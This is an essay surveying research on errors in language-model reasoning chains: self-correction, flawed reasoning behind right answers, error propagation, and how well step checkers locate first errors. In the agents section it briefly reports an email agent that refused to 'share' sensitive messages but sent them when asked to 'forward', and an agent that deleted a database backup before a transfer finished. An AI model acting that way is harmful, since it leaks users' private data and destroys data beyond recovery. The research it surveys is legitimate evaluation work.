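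In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. If a 27-hour task takes 1,000 steps and any uncorrected error ruins the result, an agent that succeeds half the time can leave an error uncorrected in only about one step in 1,400.

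The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

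These results show that a long task doesn't always need a second model to check every step. They are weaker evidence that a chain can do without external checks, because software agents usually run the code they write, read the error messages and test their work before they finish. Each failed test is an external check partway through the task. An agent might do much worse if it had to write a whole program without running it. The horizons don't measure the agent's own checking separately from what it learns from its tools.

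The November results also suggest that the progress depends on checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't easily score either task, which makes it harder for developers to use the kind of training that produced R1-Zero.

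### Do models correct their own errors?

A model may have a high success rate because it catches its mistakes or because it makes fewer of them. Several studies have therefore tested self-correction directly.

The early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

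Earlier studies had found that self-correction helped. Huang and colleagues traced this partly to the use of answer keys to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. With an answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without one, the model was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. The models could sometimes produce a better answer on a second attempt, but they couldn't reliably judge when to try again.

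These models predate reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used, and they reviewed a finished answer on request instead of checking as they wrote. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) studied why models leave errors in place. He took about 2,000 wrong answers and solutions, from trivial sums to genuine mistakes in competition mathematics. He showed each one to a model both in the user's message and, separately, as part of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Everything else stayed the same.

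Tsui measured the shortfall in accuracy when the error appeared to be the model's own:

$$\text{shortfall}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own reply than for the same errors in users' messages. With that shortfall, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages, for example, would recover from only 28% of them in its own reply.

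The models could often fix the error but didn't do so on their own. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the shortfall by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode off and the error in its own reply, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time, and 86.8% of the time with "Wait" added. With reasoning mode on, it scored 84.3% without "Wait".

Training data seems to explain much of this. In five ordinary sets of training examples, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction, probably because people write and prefer polished answers. In two large sets of chains from reasoning models, the typical chain contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 chains from a reasoning model, the shortfall fell by 76%, even though over 98% of those chains were not about mathematics. Models already trained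 to reason had little or no shortfall. This supports DeepSeek's view that a model can learn to check itself, and suggests that self-checking carries over between subjects.

A model can correct its own errors almost as often as a user's and still fail to correct about half of each. One 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains reached the right answer on 49.1% of the competition problems when the error was the user's and 48.9% when it was its own.

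The results were also much weaker for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Attribution therefore explains only a small part of why models leave their own errors uncorrected, and the rest may come from gaps in what they know. Errors from other sources may be easier to notice because the model might never have made them.

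### How often re-checking changes anything

Current reasoning models check themselves often. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label each step in the chains that four open models wrote for four sets of mathematics problems. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of a chain. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed the approach to the problem.

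About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. The models also didn't concentrate their checking where it was most needed, since the share of steps spent on reflection was highest on MATH problems, which are easier than the AIME problems in the same study.

Long and colleagues then tried to remove the wasted checks. Whenever a model began a recheck, their system looked up similar rechecks from earlier chains. If those had rarely found an error, it inserted a short remark telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, which means many of the rechecks were unnecessary.

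Rechecks can be worth having even if they usually find nothing. A 100-step chain with the proportions above would contain about 16 rechecks, and one or two would correct an error, which may be enough to make the final answer correct. The count also leaves out corrections that the model makes by changing its approach. But a recheck in which the model accepts a wrong result would count as confirming, because it changes nothing. The 85% to 95% of rechecks counted as confirming may therefore include some missed errors as well as wasted effort.

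### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A more basic problem with accuracy figures such as R1-Zero's 77.9% is that a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Right Is Not Enough* with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained on final answers. Mathematics graduate students graded the models' solutions to 146 competition problems. The final answer was right for 117 of them, or 80.1%, but the reasoning was sound for only 58, or 39.7%. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers and no sound solutions.

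The standard required every step to follow from the problem and the steps before it, so a solution would fail if it relied on a pattern seen in a few cases without proving that the pattern continued. Relying on such a pattern is a serious flaw in a proof but a reasonable way to find an answer.

Two studies found the same problem in other settings. For *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked responses to 2,500 questions in science, mathematics and engineering. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) studied three small models on arithmetic, factual and common-sense questions. Three other language models scored each step, and a chain counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8 out of 1.

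| Study | Who judged the reasoning | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Mathematics graduate students | 50% of right answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Human annotators | 17% of all responses |
| Advani | Three language models | 50% to 69% of right answers, depending on the model |

The 17% looks much lower partly because it is a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers. The studies also used different questions and standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable. None of the studies shows that training on final answers causes the problem. Guo and colleagues blame this training, but they didn't test a model trained another way, and the models in Advani's study, which weren't specialized reasoning models, had similar rates.

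Supporters of a single chain can reply that for many purposes only the answer matters. Someone who wants the factors of 8,051 can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them, however the model found them. They can also check a timetable for clashes without knowing how the model made it, and can largely judge a program by running thorough tests.

This reply works when someone can easily check the answer. Otherwise, a user can't tell a lucky guess from a wrong one, and the reasoning may be the only evidence available. The reply fails completely when the reasoning is what the user needs, as with a proof or the grounds for a legal decision. Bad reasoning also causes trouble when someone reuses it. In one of Advani's examples, a model finds 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right only because a second mistake cancels the first. Applying the same method to 200 with correct arithmetic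 would give 40 instead of 30.

Flawed reasoning may matter even to a developer who cares only about answers. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, rewarding one for any correct answer and the other only for correct answers whose reasoning a checker model judged sound. The second version scored 8.3 points higher on AIME 2024 and 9.1 points higher on AIME 2025, although both tests grade only final answers. Training with checkers that were better at spotting flawed solutions also produced better models. The trained model works without a checker, so the result is compatible with relying on a single chain once training is over. But it counts against DeepSeek's decision not to score the reasoning during training, at least where a good enough checker is available.

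## Whether early errors spoil the rest of the chain

The case for early checking depends on what usually happens to an error that no checker catches. In the bakery chain, the generator builds on the 65 from step 2, so four more steps are wasted or wrong and the user gets the wrong answer. If the generator had gone back and corrected the 65, a step checker would have saved only a few tokens. The survival formula is based on the assumption that any error no checker catches ruins the chain, while supporters of a single chain expect a well-trained generator to repair many of these errors.

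Later steps can build on an early error, and the error might also make the generator more likely to make new, unrelated mistakes. Deleting the bad step before the generator continues prevents both problems. Correcting it later may prevent only the first, because the error stays in the text.

### Chains that start badly

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME problems from two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They counted everything up to the word "Alternatively" as the first step, because these models often write that word when they change approach. The first step is therefore a first attempt at the problem, and it averaged 1,355 tokens in one of their datasets.

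The team made the model answer after only its first attempt, then compared this early answer with the one it gave after the whole chain. When the early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average, 43% lower on the hardest problems and 33% lower on the easiest. Early and final correctness had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match.

However, a bad start may only be a sign that the problem is hard. If a problem is hard for a model, its first and later attempts will tend to fail even if the first has no influence on the others. Liao and colleagues sorted the problems into three bands of difficulty, which removes only part of this effect. Their test also counts a sound but unfinished first attempt as wrong, because the model couldn't yet get the answer from it.

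Studies that start from failed chains have a different weakness, which is that they leave out errors the model repaired. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that early errors typically carried through to the end, based on chains with wrong final answers. A chain in which the model repaired an early error would end on the right answer and be missing from that sample. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also finds that errors often emerge early and spread through steps that look coherent. But it counts a passage as invalid only if its error prevents the model from reaching the right answer, which excludes repaired errors by definition. It also notes that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the state where it had gone wrong.

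Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty by comparing chains for the same question. They generated 16 chains per question with each of ten reasoning models and measured the share of steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. Chains with a larger share were less likely to be correct for every model, in both mathematics and science. When the team removed the abandoned attempts from incorrect chains, accuracy rose substantially.

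This is better evidence of a causal effect, and the effect is surprising because the models had already abandoned those attempts. Feng and colleagues conclude that models do not fully "unsee" their earlier mistakes, which is a reason to delete a bad step outright. Elimelech and colleagues' equation checker leaves the faulty line in place, so it may lose some of the benefit.

Dropping chains that start badly works whether the bad start causes the failure or only predicts it. Liao and colleagues started 64 chains per problem, had a step checker score the first 512 tokens of each, and finished only the 16 that scored best. Voting over those 16 was about as accurate as voting over all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. Rewriting a bad step, however, helps only if that step is causing the failure.

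### Planting errors on purpose

A cleaner way to find the cause is to insert an error into a chain, let the generator continue, and compare its accuracy with and without the error. The question stays the same, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Several teams have done this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Liao and colleagues took the model's own correct write-up of a solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They placed this text, followed by "Alternatively", at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy fell from 94.8% with the unaltered text to 28.5% with the altered text for one model, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for the other.

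*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers altered correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen2.5-7B, a model without special training in long reasoning, continue from the altered step. In four-step solutions, a slightly wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points at step 2, 29.6 at step 3 and 51.7 at step 4. In three-step solutions, reversing an operation, such as writing a minus for a plus, lowered accuracy by 17.9 points at step 2 and 56.8 at step 3. The researchers call this "Late-Stage Fragility" and argue that models grow more committed to a line of reasoning as they near the end.

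There is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Suppose the bakery chain is correct except that step 2 says 56 rolls are left. Step 3 then gives 11.2 bags, which is a strong hint that something is wrong, and the model has several steps in which to notice. If the only mistake is 123 instead of 122 in step 6, the model has nothing left to do but report the answer. It is perhaps more surprising that Qwen2.5-7B still got 44% of the answers right after an error in the last step. (Not every early error gives itself away. The 65 in the original chain divides neatly by 5.)

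The two experiments also agree more than their titles suggest. The altered text in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* comes first in the chain, but it contains a whole solution with the result changed, so the error is at the end of the argument. In both experiments, models had difficulty recovering from a wrong result that followed sound working.

Large losses from late errors are not evidence for or against early checking. When the error is in the last step, a check on the finished answer runs almost as soon as a step checker would.

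Liao and colleagues ran a third test, LaBoR, with errors closer to natural ones. They collected 53 competition problems, each with a failed first attempt by a 7-billion-parameter model, and kept only attempts from which neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter one had recovered. They gave these attempts to eight open reasoning models as the start of their own reasoning. Compared with starting fresh, seven models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, or about two to six problems, while the strongest, Qwen3-235B, lost none.

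These losses are far smaller than the 40% drop in the correlational study. The models and problems differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of that drop came from the problems' difficulty. More capable models weren't always more resilient. Two models fine-tuned from the same 32-billion-parameter model were much better than it at solving the problems from scratch, yet they lost 9.4 and 9.5 points when given a bad start, while the original model lost 3.7.

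The most discouraging results come from Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They inserted four kinds of text into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the right question, and a complete but wrong solution from a weaker model. Every kind reduced accuracy, by up to 92% of its original level.

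The models could usually tell that the irrelevant material was irrelevant when asked directly, but they were much worse at recognizing wrong solutions. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and solutions to altered questions, but accuracy still reached only about half its normal level at best. The team read 30 chains in which the largest model had failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but only within the irrelevant line of thought.

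| Test | What the team planted | Generators | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, altered result | A correct solution with its answer changed | Two reasoning models, 7 and 8 billion parameters | 66 and 34 points |
| Liao and colleagues, LaBoR | A real failed first attempt | Eight open reasoning models | 0 to 11 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | One wrong number in a four-step solution | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 points at step 2, 52 at step 4 |
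| Yang and colleagues | A complete wrong solution | Reasoning models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | At least half of normal accuracy, even with a reminder to think again |

The results in the table seem to differ mostly because the teams planted different kinds of errors. When the error is a single wrong number early in an easy problem, the generator has plenty of chances to recompute it. If it is given a finished wrong solution, it has little reason to continue and must reject everything it has apparently just written. The result for finished solutions is relevant to early checking, which would stop a generator before it got that far, but a step checker would normally face the smaller error first.

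Planted errors may also be poor substitutes for natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct planted errors that covered the same overall range as their real ones. The models learned to correct the planted errors reliably, but not the ones they made themselves. Tsui's results for models' own mistakes are consistent with this. Tests with a single planted error may therefore make generators look better at recovering than they are.

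A model may also fail to correct an error after it has been found. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes failed self-correction mainly to models not detecting their errors as they write, and recommends leaving detection to an outside monitor. But even with the error's location, the four open models in that study solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so a step checker that flags the right step will often have to flag the rewrite too.

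### Whether one error leads to another

The experiments above measure whether the final answer is still correct after an error, but not whether an error makes further errors more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines this in tasks where a model must track a changing state exactly, such as the order of a row of numbers as it swaps neighboring numbers. A step was wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one, a ratio of 2.87.

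The ratio doesn't show that the first error caused the second. Suppose a fifth of the puzzles are hard and have an error rate of 12% per step, the rest have a rate of 1%, and errors don't affect each other. The step after an error will still be wrong about 9% of the time, and the step after a correct one about 3% of the time, because most errors occur in the hard puzzles. Errors would also cluster if they became more common later in a chain, and Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that they do. In the model they fitted to GPT-4o's results, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step.

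Even if the whole effect were causal, 91% of the steps after an error contained no new error. Inherited errors are the greater danger in these puzzles, because one misplaced number makes every later position wrong even if the model makes no new errors.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, directly tested whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The team replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong, and measured how often it updated the total correctly. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so inherited errors did not count against the model.

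Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the invented history contained more errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the drop. Past errors affected larger models no less than smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that past errors have this effect because models are trained to predict likely text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

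Models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, which is an important exception because most current systems reason this way. The exception may not extend to harder work. Adding a number to a total doesn't require knowing how the total was reached, but someone looking for a proof may keep returning to a failed idea. Feng and colleagues found signs that reasoning models do this too.

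### When the written chain decides the answer

So far the argument has assumed that the generator relies on what it writes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by altering one step in a correct chain, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. They sorted the results into three kinds, which would look like this if someone had planted the 65 in a correct bakery chain:

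- **Bypass:** the model writes 11 bags in the next step, as if the line above said 55.
- **Self-correction:** the model remarks that 144 − 89 is 55 and carries on from there.
- **Propagation:** the model writes 13 bags and ends on 128 euros.

Gemma-2-9B bypassed the planted error in 45% of 21,238 continuations, corrected it in 27% and propagated it in 28%. The rates varied widely between tasks. The table shows how often a planted error led to a wrong answer on GSM8K, on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

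| Generator | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama depended more on the written chain when a task was harder for them, and the type of error mattered much less. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in the chains, Gemma's propagation rate was 3.9% on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's chains, passed on far fewer errors than the other two on the harder tasks.

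The division between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. The share of non-propagating continuations labeled as bypasses ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the model that sorted them. Propagation is a more reliable category, and two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they read. On BIG-Bench Hard, they found less propagation than the automatic labels showed (24% against 44% in a random sample), but still more than on the other two tests.

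Checking every step is less useful when the model bypasses errors. A checker would be right to flag a wrong step that the model goes on to ignore, but correcting it wouldn't change the answer. Gemma bypassed 94.5% of planted errors on GSM8K, so even a perfect step checker would have changed few answers there. It would have changed many more on hard problems. Jia and Mu worry that errors on those problems spread before a monitor can act. This is less of a problem if the system pauses the generator after each step until a checker approves it than if a monitor checks the text while the model is writing.

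Their results on position conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. Errors a quarter of the way through a chain propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for errors at the middle and 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through. Errors followed by nine or more steps propagated about twice as often as those followed by one or two.

Differences between the experiments explain part of the conflict. Jia and Mu never planted an error at the very end of a chain, where Zhang and colleagues found the greatest damage. Most of their chains also came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, where many of the planted errors were false assertions, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. But an error at step 3 of 4, which is also three-quarters of the way through, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K by 29.6 points, while Gemma passed on only 3.9% of planted numerical errors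 on the same test. The models or the way the teams divided the chains into steps may explain this gap, but neither paper tests either explanation. For now, difficulty is a better guide than position to where an error will do harm.

Both main models in the study have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Jia and Mu used only questions that a model had answered correctly without interference. Their results provide little evidence about problems near the limit of a model's ability, where its own errors are most common.

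### Mistakes that agents leave behind

A model that only reasons can abandon a bad idea with little harm, but when an agent acts on one, the results remain in files, databases and other people's inboxes even after the agent abandons the idea.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. The agents worked on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, which the team lengthened in controlled stages. As tasks grew longer, success held up at first and then dropped sharply, at a length that varied by setting. A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40.

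In one type, earlier errors accumulate. For example, an agent builds a database table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high. This is the bakery error on a larger scale, but it is harder to undo because the agent has to remember which results came from the bad table and rebuild them all, instead of recomputing one figure. In another example, a command fails without an error message and the agent carries on as if it had worked.

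Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors are especially damaging because they often arise early and can turn a local mistake into an irreversible failure. Like other studies of failed chains, however, theirs left out early planning errors that agents noticed and fixed. METR's measurements show that newer agents finish much longer tasks, so they must make fewer early planning errors or repair more of them.

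Some actions can't be undone. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before the transfer is complete. When the transfer fails, the agent may recognize its mistake but still have no way to recover the data. The paper also describes an email agent that refused to "share" messages containing sensitive data but sent them when someone asked it to "forward" them.

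For irreversible actions, how soon an agent notices a mistake matters as much as whether it does. Suppose an agent catches every error, but only after five more actions, and one action in 20 is irreversible. The chance that it has done something irreversible by then is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. A check before each irreversible action, like the one *interwhen* applies to refunds, would prevent this. It would also add little overhead, because it would apply to only one action in 20.

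### An experiment for current models

None of these studies measures how much a frontier model's own early errors cost it. Most used models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and the planted errors may not resemble the errors that stronger models make. The quantity of interest is the difference that one step makes when everything before it stays the same:

$$\Delta_k = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step } k \text{ correct}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{step } k \text{ wrong}).$$

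A team with access to a current model could measure it as follows:

1. Sample many chains on hard problems with checkable answers. Have experts, helped by external checks, mark the first error in each chain, including chains that end on the right answer.
2. Cut each chain just before its first error and let the model rewrite that step until the experts accept a version.
3. Let the model finish the chain 50 times from the wrong step and 50 times from the corrected one. Compare the accuracy and the number of tokens.
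4. As a control, replace some correct steps with other correct versions, to see how much a rewrite changes the outcome when there is no error to remove.

Fifty continuations of each kind would give only a rough estimate for any one error, but the average over several hundred errors should be accurate to within a few points. The main additions to the sampling in *Math-Shepherd* are the corrected version of the same step and the experts' marking of the first error.

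If $\Delta_k$ were close to zero for early steps, a step checker could reduce token use but would rarely change an answer. If it were large on hard problems and small on easy ones, as Jia and Mu's results suggest, developers could reserve step-by-step checking for the hard ones. Running the same test with different length limits would show whether models recover only when they are allowed long chains.

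Outside researchers can't easily run this experiment on the strongest models. Liao and colleagues found that the interfaces to closed models generally don't let users insert text into the model's reasoning, and Yang and colleagues excluded such models for a similar reason. A developer, or an evaluator working inside one, would have to run it. For agents, they would also need to save a copy of the files and databases at each first error, so that both versions of the step could start from the same state.

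## Whether checkers can find the first error

An early error can lead to a wrong answer on a hard problem, and a step checker can prevent this only if it identifies the wrong step. If a checker accepts step 2 of the bakery chain and rejects step 6, the generator will rewrite the final sum but keep the incorrect count of 65 rolls from step 2.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the case for checkers relies on Cobbe and colleagues' claim that judging a solution is generally easier than producing one. This is true of Sudoku. Solving a hard puzzle can take a long search, but checking a filled grid takes 27 simple tests, one for each row, column and box. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the digits, and a failed test shows which row, column or box breaks the rules.

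A long proof in ordinary language has no such list of tests. The reader has to work out what each step claims, which earlier results it uses, and whether a phrase like "the other case is similar" hides a gap. Sometimes the reader can confirm a step only by proving it, which is part of solving the problem. Translating the proof into Lean would restore the simple tests, but the translator would have to fill in everything the original leaves out.

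Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, compared solving with checking by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions to competition problems. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking tends to be easier. However, the comparison favors checking. About 58% of the steps in their dataset are correct, so a checker that passed every step would judge 58% of them correctly. A checker would beat that figure just by flagging more incorrect steps than correct ones.

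How well a model solves problems is also a poor guide to how well it checks solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* compares eleven models as both writers and judges of proofs for the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Better writers were usually better at rejecting flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78), but writing ability correlated only weakly with overall checking ability (0.21). GPT-5.5, the best writer, accepted just 53% of the valid proofs. On the full set of 888 proofs, it wrongly rejected 95, 94 of them because it was too strict about harmless omissions or notation.

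Judging an alleged error is easier for a checker than finding one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b research-level proofs and asked whether each was valid. They also showed it specific alleged errors and asked whether each was real and serious. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on alleged errors. The comparison is rough because the two scores cover different sets of questions, but an alleged error gives the checker one definite thing to test, while a whole proof also requires it to work out where to look.

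### How researchers score error location

ProcessBench, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, made finding the first error a standard test. Its problems range in difficulty from GSM8K to olympiad level. A checker reads a whole model-written solution and returns the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error.

Let $a$ be the share of correct solutions for which the checker returns −1, and $b$ the share of flawed solutions for which it returns exactly the right position. The score is their harmonic mean:

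$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A checker that accepts everything has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it scores 0. One that accepts 90% of correct solutions and locates 30% of first errors scores 45 out of 100, well below the simple average of 60.

The score gives no credit for a near miss, so only an answer of 2 counts on the bakery chain. An answer of 1 fails, although rolling back to step 1 would have removed the error. An answer of 3 also fails, although it would at least have stopped the wrong answer of 128 euros from reaching the user.

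Proofs by language models often contain a small slip before the flaw that invalidates the argument, so the first error isn't always the important one. For *AdvancedMathBench*, experts therefore marked the first fatal error separately from errors that a minor correction could fix.

### What happened on harder proofs

By 2025, the best step checkers scored close to 80 on ProcessBench. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues published Hard2Verify, which tests checkers on the work of stronger generators. They took 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Annotators, most with advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions.

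Under the strict labeling rule, a step is wrong if it contains a mistake, lacks sufficient justification or builds on an earlier mistake. By this standard, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading step checker, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model used as a checker, scored 58.0 and 2.5 on the same benchmarks. The weaker checkers failed mainly because they passed nearly every step. In one case, a generator proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. A mid-sized checker accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

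Scores like 37.3 are above random guessing, although Pandit and colleagues describe them as below it. They use a baseline of 50, which would be correct only if a guess were right half the time. The solutions average about nine steps, so a checker that accepted half of them at random and picked a random step in the rest would score about 10. The step checker therefore found some errors, though far fewer than on ProcessBench.

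The fall between the two tests has several causes. The problems are harder, the generators make subtler mistakes, and unproved claims count as errors. Many step checkers also learned to predict whether a chain could still reach the right final answer, which helps little when the task is a proof.

The newest scores for locating first errors come from *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026). The team noticed that weak checkers often write an explanation that just defends a verdict, for example by repeating a wrong calculation instead of redoing it. The activations at the paragraph break before each explanation already indicated whether the checker was leaning towards accepting or rejecting. The team averaged the activations that preceded correct rejections and subtracted the average of those that preceded missed errors. Adding this difference to the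 checker's activations made it stricter, and a similar adjustment made it more lenient. A small network chose which adjustment to apply by estimating whether the whole solution was correct.

| Checker | Date of test | Score on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | October 2025 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5, asked for the first error | October 2025 | 69.7 |
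| GPT-5, asked to judge every step | October 2025 | 75.7 |
| FARE-20B, a small trained checker | May 2026 | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B with adjusted strictness | May 2026 | 51.1 |

With the adjustment, FARE-20B accepted 81% of correct solutions but located only 37% of first errors. Majority voting over eight separate checks had raised its score by about one point. None of the newer scores beats GPT-5's, but Zhou and colleagues applied their method only to small open models, and today's frontier models may do better.

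Nie and colleagues reported higher results in October 2026, but on an easier task. They measured how many flawed solutions a checker rejects when it may reject at most 5% of the valid ones. Their system, OSVerify, searches for possible errors in the whole solution, then in its halves and quarters. It judges each alleged error 16 times and rejects the solution if any alleged error gets enough votes. With gpt-oss-120b, it rejected 84.7% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, compared with 69.2% for voting on whole solutions. A version with a different search method reached 94.4%.

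These figures measure how often the system rejects a flawed solution, and the error it confirms may not be the first. They are also somewhat inflated because the team chose the voting threshold using the same solutions. Hard2Verify has only about 42 entirely correct solutions, so the 5% limit allows the system to wrongly reject about two of them.

Using frontier models, OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints the team examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results still held after the corrections. This is strong evidence that checkers can find real errors in research mathematics, although nobody knows how many errors the system missed.

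### Small and frontier models as judges

Early checking will be expensive if it needs a frontier model to judge every step. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026), Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested whether smaller models could judge proofs instead. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. The models judged each proof as a whole and didn't have to locate the error.

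The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap in consistency was larger, with smaller models up to 25% less likely than frontier models to give the same verdict every time when they judged the same proof three times. A system that uses a smaller model as its judge might accept a step on one run and delete it on the next.

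The smaller models' extra mistakes were mostly missed errors. Sometimes a judge repeated the flawed argument and approved it. At other times it supplied a missing argument and passed the proof as though the writer had included it.

The wording of the instructions affected every model's results. When a prompt told the judges to evaluate the proof strictly, step by step, they missed very few errors but rejected many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge reading step by step may overlook how the wider structure of a proof resolves an apparent problem. A step checker used during generation faces the same difficulty because it has only the part written so far.

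Some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the human labels. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed 20 proofs that people had labeled correct but GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in 9 of them and a minor error in another 9, and its objection was unfounded in only 2. Strict judges may therefore be better than their scores suggest, at least when they are strong models.

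Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. It found 12 that together let gpt-oss-120b identify 137 of 140 known errors, while the strictest single prompt caught 108. One of the 12 made use of the judge's tendency to repair proofs silently. It instructed the judge to fix the proof and to reject it if the fix was more than trivial.

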